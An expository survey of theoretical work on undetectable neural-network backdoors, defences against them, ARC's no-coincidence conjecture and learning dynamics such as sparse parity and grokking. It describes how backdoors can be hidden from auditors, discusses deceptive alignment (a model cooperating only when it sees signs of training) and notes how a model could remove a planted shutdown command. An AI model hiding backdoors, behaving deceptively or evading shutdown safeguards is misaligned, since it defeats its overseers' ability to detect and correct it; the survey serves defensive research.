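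This weakens the result considerably. An outsider's attack that worked on backdoored networks but not on honest ones could be used to tell the two apart, which the paper's theorem rules out. The attack must therefore work about as well on honest networks, so the company has planted a backdoor in a kind of model that anyone could already fool. The criticism doesn't refute the proof of undetectability, and Bogdanov and colleagues still describe the 2022 networks as computationally undetectable. It also doesn't affect the black-box theorem, which includes a proof that outsiders cannot find the altered inputs. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a lecture Vafa gave at MIT in April 2026, states the black-box theorem for all classifiers and the white-box result for "a limited class of models". Aaronson may have had further problems in mind, and he thinks more work is needed to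 clarify the situation.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a white-box theorem that gives a lower bound on the key holder's advantage. Their key holder can produce pairs of different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. They define the strength of a backdoor as the smallest output gap an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap in the key holder's pairs. A strength above 1 means the key holder has an advantage. The theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Apart from smaller factors, the strength is at least 2ⁿᐟᵐ.

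The hiding is also statistical, so it works even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The auditor's advantage in the guessing game is at most about √(m/n), or roughly 1% if n is 10,000 times m. An unlimited auditor could find the key holder's pairs by exhaustive search, but that wouldn't distinguish the network from an honest one, because honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too.

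### Defence as a game

One way to prevent planting is to make the company prove that it trained the network honestly. A trusted party supplies the random numbers, and the company delivers the network with a short cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. Alam and Saalmann note that such proofs are not yet efficient enough for large models and cannot show that the training data were trustworthy.

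The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that, after delivery, a defender can check whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. The defender may then not need to judge the whole network. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this task as a game played with a class F of functions that map n-bit strings to 0 or 1.

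1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A trigger x\* comes at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which it is.

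The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise defence could fail even for very simple functions, such as those that output 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger x\* could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x\*, and an f\* that outputs 1 only on some other random string. In either case, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

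If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can be labelled in all 2ᵈ possible ways by functions in F. The best confidence the defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. Defence works if the altered inputs are much rarer than one in d.

To see why this limit exists, suppose the attacker spreads D evenly over d inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker starts from a random labelling and flips only the label of x\*. This changes one of the d labels, and the new labelling looks just as random as the old one.

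When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can relearn the function they were given. They draw about 1/(5ε) inputs and label them with the given function. At least four times in five, the sample contains none of the altered inputs. They fit a new function from F to the sample, see what it predicts for the suspect input, and repeat with new samples. If most of the predictions differ from the given function's output on that input, the input is probably a trigger. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to defend against, even though they are harder to find by ordinary testing. But the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for large models the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The strategy in the proof also takes exponential time.

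A polynomial-time defender can use the same strategy if F is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly correct function from labelled examples, whatever their distribution. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least in a model where all programs have access to the same enormous table of random values. Christiano and colleagues use the table to define a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Defence is trivial, however, because any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no valid f\*. The researchers conjecture that one-way functions would give a similar example without the table.

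If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. Even when the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, a polynomial-time defender who has both the circuit and the trigger can do no better than guess, up to a negligible margin. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because d grows only polynomially with n while ε = 2⁻ⁿ. Since neural networks can simulate Boolean circuits, no efficient defence works for all neural networks either.

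For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that runs much faster than learning. It follows the suspect input down the tree and rejects it if it ends at a very deep leaf. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. If the trees can disagree on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, at least one of the depths must be 30 or more. It is probably b, because a random input has less than one chance in a million of getting that deep in an original tree with 1,000 leaves.

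They call this defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function reached its answer. ARC pursues the same idea for neural networks as mechanistic anomaly detection. The defence does not extend easily even to Boolean formulas. Thomas Read found a pair of formulas that disagree only on one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of bits at least one time in eight, so the trigger does nothing unusual at any single gate.

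### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who only wants reliable answers might not care whether the model has a backdoor. One remedy in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to an input many times and average the model's outputs, so that slight alterations to the input have little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. The attacker can also corrupt the model on every input near a chosen one.

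*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing off germs that nobody can see. The underlying idea dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. One can still find x + y by picking a random number u and using the program to compute (x + u) + (y − u). This takes three calls, and all three are correct about 61% of the time. After enough repetitions with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

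A similar method works for polynomials over a finite number system, as Alam and Saalmann explain. To evaluate a polynomial of degree d at x\*, the defender draws a random line through x\* and queries the model at d + 1 other points on it. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs, all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3. On the line, the polynomial has only one variable, so d + 1 correct values determine it, including its value at x\*.

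Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to real-valued inputs, which requires sampling the points on the line more carefully. They can correct individual answers when the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For some Boolean tasks, including those whose labels follow a shallow decision tree or depend on only a few inputs, they can produce an entire clean model.

They guarantee that the corrected answer will be nearly the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, and that it will be accurate on average, though not necessarily on every input. Unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker may choose the input but has no control over the task. The method needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the model beyond an accuracy that the defender can check, so a defender can be safe from a backdoor without understanding the network. However,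 the task must have the right mathematical structure, and Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has anything similar.

A backdoor planted as a safeguard, like the hidden shutdown command described earlier, is unreliable if it is easy to remove. Aaronson points out that a model could get around the command by overwriting its own output, or by training a second AI with the same goals but without the command. He asks how to define an "unremovable" backdoor, meaning one that a model can remove only by losing capabilities that serve its goals. The definition has to include some such loss, since anyone with enough data and computing power can discard a model and train another.

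### A planted secret needs a planter

The 2022 white-box theorem shows that a network's weights can hide a backdoor in the sense that no efficient reader can tell the backdoored network from an honest one. An efficient method that reliably finds something in honest networks of that kind will therefore also find it in backdoored ones. The theorem doesn't show that weights can hide everything or that honest networks are hard to read, so it doesn't make interpretability hopeless.

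All the proofs also involve someone who knows a secret and uses it to choose the function, the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker with less control, who influences training only through the labels of some examples. These labels follow a secret rule about which inputs count as triggers. The training procedure has to learn this rule to install the backdoor, so the attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn. If the attack works, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well.

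Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when finding the rule meant solving a standard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. The defender also gets only another network that recognises triggers, not a description of the rule that a person could read.

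Ordinary training has no attacker who writes a secret into the weights, and what gradient descent can find is a separate question from what an attacker can construct. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and stop when those signs are missing. They think training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits but could plausibly produce networks obfuscated in a looser sense. Developers would also have the training data and a full record of the training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily spot the trigger.

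The analogy is also less favourable to the defender because the trigger in the game is random, whereas the inputs on which a deceptive model stops cooperating would depend on its design and training data. Relearning the function might then reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process caused it. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues put more hope in mechanistic defences, though they have few examples of them.

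Some questions about a network are hard to answer even when there is no attacker. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the random first layer guarantees that some pairs of different inputs get almost the same output, even if everyone was honest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair without the key. A claim that one of these networks always gives clearly different outputs for different inputs would be false, but nobody without the key could feasibly produce a counterexample.

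## Whether every surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation

Even if no input makes a network do a certain thing, there may be no short proof of this. ARC hopes that something weaker than a proof is always available, an idea it takes from how mathematicians think about statements they believe but cannot prove.

### Reasons for coincidences

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Timothy Gowers discusses why his fellow mathematicians are so sure that π is a normal number. In a normal number, every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence, so each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Nobody has proved this for π, or even ruled out that all its digits from some point on are 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that if π had a bias, there would have to be a reason for it, and almost any reason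 he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without turning up a pattern.

The general principle is that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Gowers applies this only to fairly natural statements. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but to twelve decimal places it is 262537412640768743.999999999999. It comes so close because it equals a series that begins 640320³ + 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

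A reason in this sense need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, which is that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes.

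### The conjecture

In 2023 ARC formulated a version of Gowers's principle that is precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the circuit as a whole only shuffles the strings of a given length. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be this property (which has nothing to do with the complexity class P):

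No input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string w, such that:

- for every C with property P, some w of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no w makes V accept.

To draw a random circuit, ARC suggests using n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned bits and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions from three bits to three bits.

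Suppose a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle, as researchers conjecture that it does at sufficient depth. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of leading to an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does so is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 3 there are 64 such inputs, and the chance is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. For n = 10 there are about a million, and the chance is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁰.

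Even at these odds, many circuits could have property P by chance when n = 10, because ARC's recipe allows more than 2^20,000 circuits. But as n grows, the number of circuits increases much more slowly than the odds against P. At n = 20, there are fewer than 2^232,000 circuits, and each has a chance of about 2^(−1,500,000) of having P, so we shouldn't expect even one to have it by chance.

Some circuits have the property. If C flips every bit, an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. The reason is clear from the circuit, which is a row of 3n NOT gates. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure of this kind, and that a short string can describe it. It thinks the string may never need to be much longer than the description of the circuit.

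### Why the conjecture says 99% and not 100%

Suppose V had to reject every circuit without property P, whatever the advice. The advice would then be a short proof that the property holds, and deciding P would be in NP. But deciding P is coNP-hard, so NP would equal coNP. Like most complexity theorists, ARC believes these classes are different.

To see why deciding P is coNP-hard, take any Boolean circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit C whose input consists of three blocks, x, y and z, of n bits each. C always leaves x and y alone. It also leaves z alone if D(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Running C twice restores the input, so C is reversible. Now let z be all zeros. The output ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1, and in n ones if D(x) = 0. P(C) therefore holds exactly when D outputs 0 on every input, in other words when D is unsatisfiable, and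 deciding that is coNP-complete. (A footnote by ARC says that P(C) holds when D is satisfiable, which is the wrong way round, but its conclusion is correct.)

For example, suppose D computes the two-clause formula from the section on exact questions, which is true at (0, 0, 1). Then C maps 001000000 to itself, so P fails. If D instead computes the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula, C maps every input ending in 000 to an output ending in 111, so P holds.

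The 99% condition makes verification much easier. Every circuit built from some D in this way flips either all or none of its last n bits, which a random circuit would almost never do. Given advice that describes this pattern, V can accept the circuit without determining whether D is satisfiable. V will accept many circuits that lack property P, but these are a tiny fraction of all circuits.

ARC gives another example, in which a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent structure. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P, and the unchanged bits might be the only structure the advice can describe. V would then also accept the 63% that lack P, because they have the same structure. So acceptance shows only that a circuit has some structure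 that could make P hold. ARC thinks of such advice as a heuristic argument, and sees a working verifier as a step towards a formal theory of these arguments.

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC suggests that any percentage below 100 might do, perhaps with longer advice or a slower verifier. One commenter worked out an argument for this. Suppose V accepts, with suitable advice, 1% of the circuits that lack property P, which we can call false alarms. The advice that V accepts and an input that violates P together give a short proof that a circuit is a false alarm, so recognising false alarms is in NP. Since deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, some fast procedure f turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm.

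The improved verifier takes advice about both C and f(C), and accepts only if V accepts both. If C has property P, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) also has the property, and both pass. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks the property, and V may reject it. If V rejects f(C) for at least a fraction δ of false alarms, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to at most (1 − δ)%, and after m rounds to at most (1 − δ)ᵐ%. If δ is 1/10, 44 rounds are enough to bring the rate below 0.01%.

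The weak point is the assumption about δ, because f might preserve whatever structure led V to accept the false alarm. The computation required also rises steeply, since f can make the circuit larger in every round. For this reason, the argument never reaches 100% and doesn't show that the conjecture would imply NP = coNP.

### Versions that did not work

ARC tried two simpler conjectures first. One was about circuits with n input bits and a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But random circuits don't behave like random functions. Under some natural ways of sampling them, most deep circuits give the same output on every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if every output is 1, which would make the conjecture true for a reason unrelated to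 explanations.

ARC then considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence was that no input produces an all-zero output. A few test runs can't show whether this holds, because even a circuit that behaves like a random function outputs all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ. But a randomly chosen circuit could be nearly constant. Reversible circuits avoid this problem because they never send two inputs to the same output.

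A commenter noticed that the choice of gates also matters. The Toffoli gate flips one bit only when two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zeros string to itself and never has property P. A verifier that rejects everything would then satisfy the conjecture. ARC avoids this by using all 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

Before it turned to circuits, ARC had proved a no-coincidence theorem about graphs, which *A computational no-coincidence principle* includes in its comments. Take three groups of n points, and join each pair of points from different groups with probability about 1/√n. If n is 10,000, there will be about three million edges and one million triangles, with a standard deviation of about two thousand triangles. The outrageous coincidence is for the number of triangles to be well above n^1.75, which is ten million in this case. For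 large n, a verifier with suitable advice can accept every such graph while accepting hardly any random ones, in time proportional to the number of edges. (The time limit is important, because a polynomial-time verifier could simply count the triangles.)

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the theorem to longer polygons and to permanents, a quantity computed from a matrix. Permanents are #P-hard to compute, so surprising values can have short explanations even when the quantity is hard to calculate. But ARC decided these settings were too simple to test the principle properly.

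### Random neural networks

A network with random weights may also give nearly the same output on every input. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this happens. They study MLPs with independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that the typical size of a neuron's value stays the same from layer to layer. Let k be the correlation between the values that two different inputs produce at a neuron, before it applies the nonlinear function σ. In a very wide network, the correlation one layer later is

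c(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where E is the average and z, z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian variables, with correlation k between z₁ and z₂.

If the two values are uncorrelated, this becomes c(0) = E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]. Unless σ has an average of zero, c(0) is positive, so the layer creates a correlation where there was none. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations shrink exponentially with depth if σ is nonlinear and E[σ(z)] = 0. If the average is not zero, the correlations approach a positive value instead. (The theorem excludes pairs in which one input is a multiple of the other.)

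For standard Gaussian inputs, the ReLU function has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 at one layer of a ReLU network, their correlation rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers and eventually approaches 1. If we subtract the average and use σ(z) = ReLU(z) − 1/√(2π), the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 instead. (Aaronson mistakenly gives the shift as 1/√π in his talk.) Tanh needs no shift because its positive and negative values cancel out, but the logistic sigmoid does need one because all its values lie between 0 and 1.

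These results rely on an approximation that leaves out effects of order 1/n², where n is the network's width. Even if those effects are small, the width must grow exponentially with depth for the outputs to become nearly independent, so the networks are far wider for their depth than those used in practice. The remaining dependence is only polynomially small, not exponentially small as it is for random reversible circuits. The theorem also covers a fixed set of inputs, while the conjecture involves exponentially many.

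In the neural-network version of the conjecture, P(C) means that no input from a given set makes all n outputs negative. Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as a catastrophe, such as an AI system killing everyone.

However, the conjecture that Dunbar and Aaronson state has a problem. Their inputs are strings of n entries, each −1 or 1, so there are 2ⁿ of them. If each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, then on average one input does, and about 37% of random networks have property P. No verifier can accept all of these networks and still reject 99% of random networks. The version in Aaronson's talk avoids this by using 2n input bits, which lowers the chance of P to about e^(−2ⁿ).

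### The dispute over whether it is true

ARC relies mainly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle, which is that a property this unlikely should not occur by chance, so a circuit that has it should have some special structure. ARC also has a little experimental evidence. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, it reports sampling small reversible circuits that have property P and finding that it was obvious from looking at them why they have it. But a small circuit has little room for structure that is hard to understand, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

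Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture. He suspects that when a network has the property, the reason will by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One commenter appealed to computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the behaviour of many simple systems has no shorter explanation than running them. ARC replied that ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true without any special reason. The principle applies only when we wouldn't expect even one case to arise by chance, and ARC chose property P with this in mind.

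The commenter also cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some true statements have only extremely long proofs in a given formal system, and argued that any system of heuristic arguments would have similar gaps. ARC answered that the verifier doesn't have to treat the advice as a proof and only has to distinguish circuits that might have property P from random ones. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, including any that someone designs to exploit a gap in the verifier. An estimate of what happens by chance doesn't apply to designed circuits.

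Obfuscating a circuit does not give an easy counterexample. Suppose the original circuit has property P for a simple reason. The advice for the obfuscated circuit can then consist of the original circuit, the reason, and the random numbers used in the obfuscation. The verifier can repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches.

A verifier can also accept any circuit whose advice is at least eight bits shorter than the standard list of gates and wires, provided a fixed program can quickly expand that advice into the full circuit. Fewer than 1 in 128 random circuits have a description this short, so accepting them all still meets the 99% condition. A counterexample would therefore need circuits that have property P but are almost as hard as random ones to compress into a form that a fast program can expand.

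### Whether anyone could settle it

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because there may be no way to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. But researchers might still find a particular verifier that very probably works.

Refuting the conjecture would settle the most famous open problem in the field, whether the classes P and NP are equal. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier could check property P exactly, and the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which implies that P and NP differ too.

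A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that nobody could exhibit a proven counterexample, because the proof that its circuits have property P could serve as the advice. ARC agreed that this argument applies to an explicit family of circuits, but pointed out that a proof might show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. A refutation could also rest on unproved assumptions, as most results in cryptography do.

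The conjecture appears to be still open as of October 2026. ARC's researchers had not worked on it directly for a while when ARC published it. Aaronson said in late 2025 that he and Dunbar had not answered the question, and had only made it possible to ask it properly about random neural networks.

### What the answer would mean for trained networks

ARC says its research agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture. It wants to explain fully why a trained network predicts its training data so much better than a random network would, and it expects such explanations to exist because it expects every surprising mathematical structure to have one. If the conjecture were false, ARC says it might lose faith in that expectation and change direction, though it would first want to know whether only the wording was wrong. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for a trivial reason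 than false for a trivial reason.

Dunbar and Aaronson think refuting the conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect to find them in AI models. That seems too strong, because the conjecture is false if every verifier misses some circuits with property P, and those circuits might be so contrived that training would never produce them.

If the conjecture is true, suitable advice always exists, but finding it may take exponential time. For example, it may take that long for someone who receives an obfuscated circuit without the original. Since V also accepts some circuits that lack property P, its accepting a network would not guarantee that the network never does something catastrophic.

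We might also explain a network's performance and still learn little about the dangers people worry about. One commenter asked whether it would count as an explanation to say that a network has memorised a compressed version of its data and interpolates between the entries. ARC replied that its explanations would probably contain many learned regularities, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack". The commenter doubted that this would help much with alignment, since a model's memorised rules could still interact in harmful ways.

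Another commenter proposed a version of the conjecture for transformers, in which the surprising property is that the network predicts some source of text well on average. But a verifier could test this without advice by running the network on random samples of the text, the same shortcut that undermined ARC's earliest version. Advice is useful only when the surprising property concerns every input, or inputs too rare to sample. Training also adjusts the weights to improve average performance, so part of the explanation for good average performance is how the weights were trained.

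## What can be proved about the networks that training produces

Training can't produce every network. It is an efficient process that starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data, so it may be unable to produce some of the hard cases in earlier sections. One example is the neuron that outputs 1 only on a secret 100-bit password. A random 100-bit string has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being the password, so the labels in a training set of random strings would almost certainly all be 0, and no method could learn the password from such data. Theorists want to know which functions training can find, and whether these limits make the resulting networks easier to understand.

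Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights slightly to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and it determines the direction of each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

### Sparse parity

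Sparse parity is a standard test of what this process can find. Each input is a string of n random bits, written as 1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k of them. The learner must find which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets. Thirty examples almost always contain enough information to identify the right one, since any given wrong set matches all thirty labels with probability only 2⁻³⁰.

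The difficulty is that a guess with most of the correct bits is no more accurate than a guess with none. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, the guess x₁x₂x₄ is right exactly half the time, and so is x₄x₅x₆.

This becomes a lower bound in the statistical-query model. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives only the average of q over the data, with an error of up to τ. Since y is 1 or −1, we can write q(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x). The average of g is the same for every hidden set, so the learner can only get information about the set from the correlation between h and the true parity. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, like perpendicular directions in space, so the squares of h's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of these correlations can therefore be larger than τ, and the query can't distinguish between the sets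 whose parities have smaller correlations.

With τ = 0.1, one query can test at most 100 of the 19,600 sets, so the learner needs about 196 queries. A smaller τ reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. In general, T queries suffice only if T/τ² is at least proportional to nᵏ, so the learner can do little better than try every set.

Each entry of a gradient is an average over examples, so the bound applies to gradient descent on any network design, as long as the gradients have limited accuracy. It doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination. If we rewrite the bits as 0 and 1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in 50 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about n³ steps, whatever k is. But even a few wrong labels make this method fail. For noisy sparse parity, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition,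 with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary networks learn sparse parities in a number of steps close to this limit. They trained 15 designs, including MLPs with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, on problems with up to 30 bits and k = 2, 3 or 4. At the best learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in every setting reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers also succeeded, but less reliably with small batches. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly fell.

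The experiments suggest that this is not a random search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs did. If the networks were searching at random, very wide ones would run many searches in parallel and should learn sooner, but they were not much faster than moderately wide ones. Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy, but an MLP still learned a three-bit parity of 50 bits when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, so the networks weren't using that method either.

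Barak and colleagues show where the information comes from by looking at a single neuron, ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), with every weight starting at 1. If the loss is −y times the output, the gradient for weight i is minus the average of

y · xᵢ · [1 if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0, otherwise 0].

If bit i is in the hidden set, it appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels out, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The shorter product correlates more strongly with whether the sum of all the bits is positive. For n = 51 and k = 4, the gradient has size about 0.00115 for each weight on a bit in the hidden set and 0.00007 for the others. Detecting this difference reliably in one step would take several million examples.

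Their theorem extends this idea to the full training of a two-layer ReLU network whose width depends on k but hardly on n. It requires k to be even and n to be odd, which excludes the example with n = 50 and k = 3. It also requires a special random initialization and batches of roughly nᵏ examples. With batches that large, the right bits stand out after a single step, so the theorem doesn't explain why small batches work in the experiments.

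To explain the plateau, they analysed a simpler network. It splits the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums together. In an idealised version of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and with every weight starting at 1, the irrelevant weights never change. The relevant weights all have the same value v, which grows according to

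dv/dt = vᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, then grows without limit as t approaches 1. But if each block has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant bits add up to a random total of around 100, much larger than a weight of 10. So the error is still above 49.9% after 90% of the training time, and it falls to 49% only after about 97%. Barak and colleagues proved that for k ≥ 3 the fraction of training time during which the error stays near 50% approaches 100% as the blocks get larger.

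A progress measure is a quantity that predicts how soon training will succeed. A simple example is the largest change in any weight since the start, which rises steadily during the plateau and behaves differently when the labels are pure noise. Progress measures can be trivial. For example, the number of sets tried so far is a progress measure for a program that tries every set in a fixed order.

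In the single-neuron experiments, the loss began to fall once the relevant weights were larger than all the others. At that point, anyone could tell from the weights which bits mattered.

### Finding a progress measure by reverse-engineering

Researchers can also look for a progress measure in a finished network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This delayed improvement is called grokking.

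The network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency w, which is a multiple of 2π/113, it represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It combines these using standard trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms

cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. The network uses five frequencies, and wrong answers that score high on one generally score low on others. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%. Removing any of the five made the loss much higher.

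They then measured two losses at earlier stages of the same training run. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which shows that the network was shifting to the trigonometric method, although ordinary training and test loss hardly changed. Test loss dropped only in the final phase, when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

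In both this study and the parity experiments, a sudden improvement follows gradual changes in the weights. Barak and colleagues derived their measure from a theory of the gradient. Nanda and colleagues instead needed to know which five frequencies the finished network would use, and they say their measures can't predict when the improvement will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, researchers usually find progress measures as Nanda and colleagues did, and grokking remains the most complete demonstration.

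The review also describes an explanation of grokking that did make successful predictions. Varma and colleagues (2023) treated grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising parts of the network, which differ in how efficiently they fit the data under weight decay. They predicted two new behaviours and then confirmed both in experiments. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising.

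### Theorems about learned features

A network can add using sines and cosines, but that doesn't show that training has to find this method. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) calls this the missing "forward" question and tries to derive the frequencies from the training data. It objects that an earlier analysis began by breaking the weights down into frequencies, which assumed that frequencies were the right thing to look for.

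Several papers give partial answers. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) presents a theory in which a two-layer network learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the data. In one test, the data contained three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks throughout training and describes grokking in three stages, with weight decay removing the frequencies that the solution doesn't need. Both papers deal with simpler networks than the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

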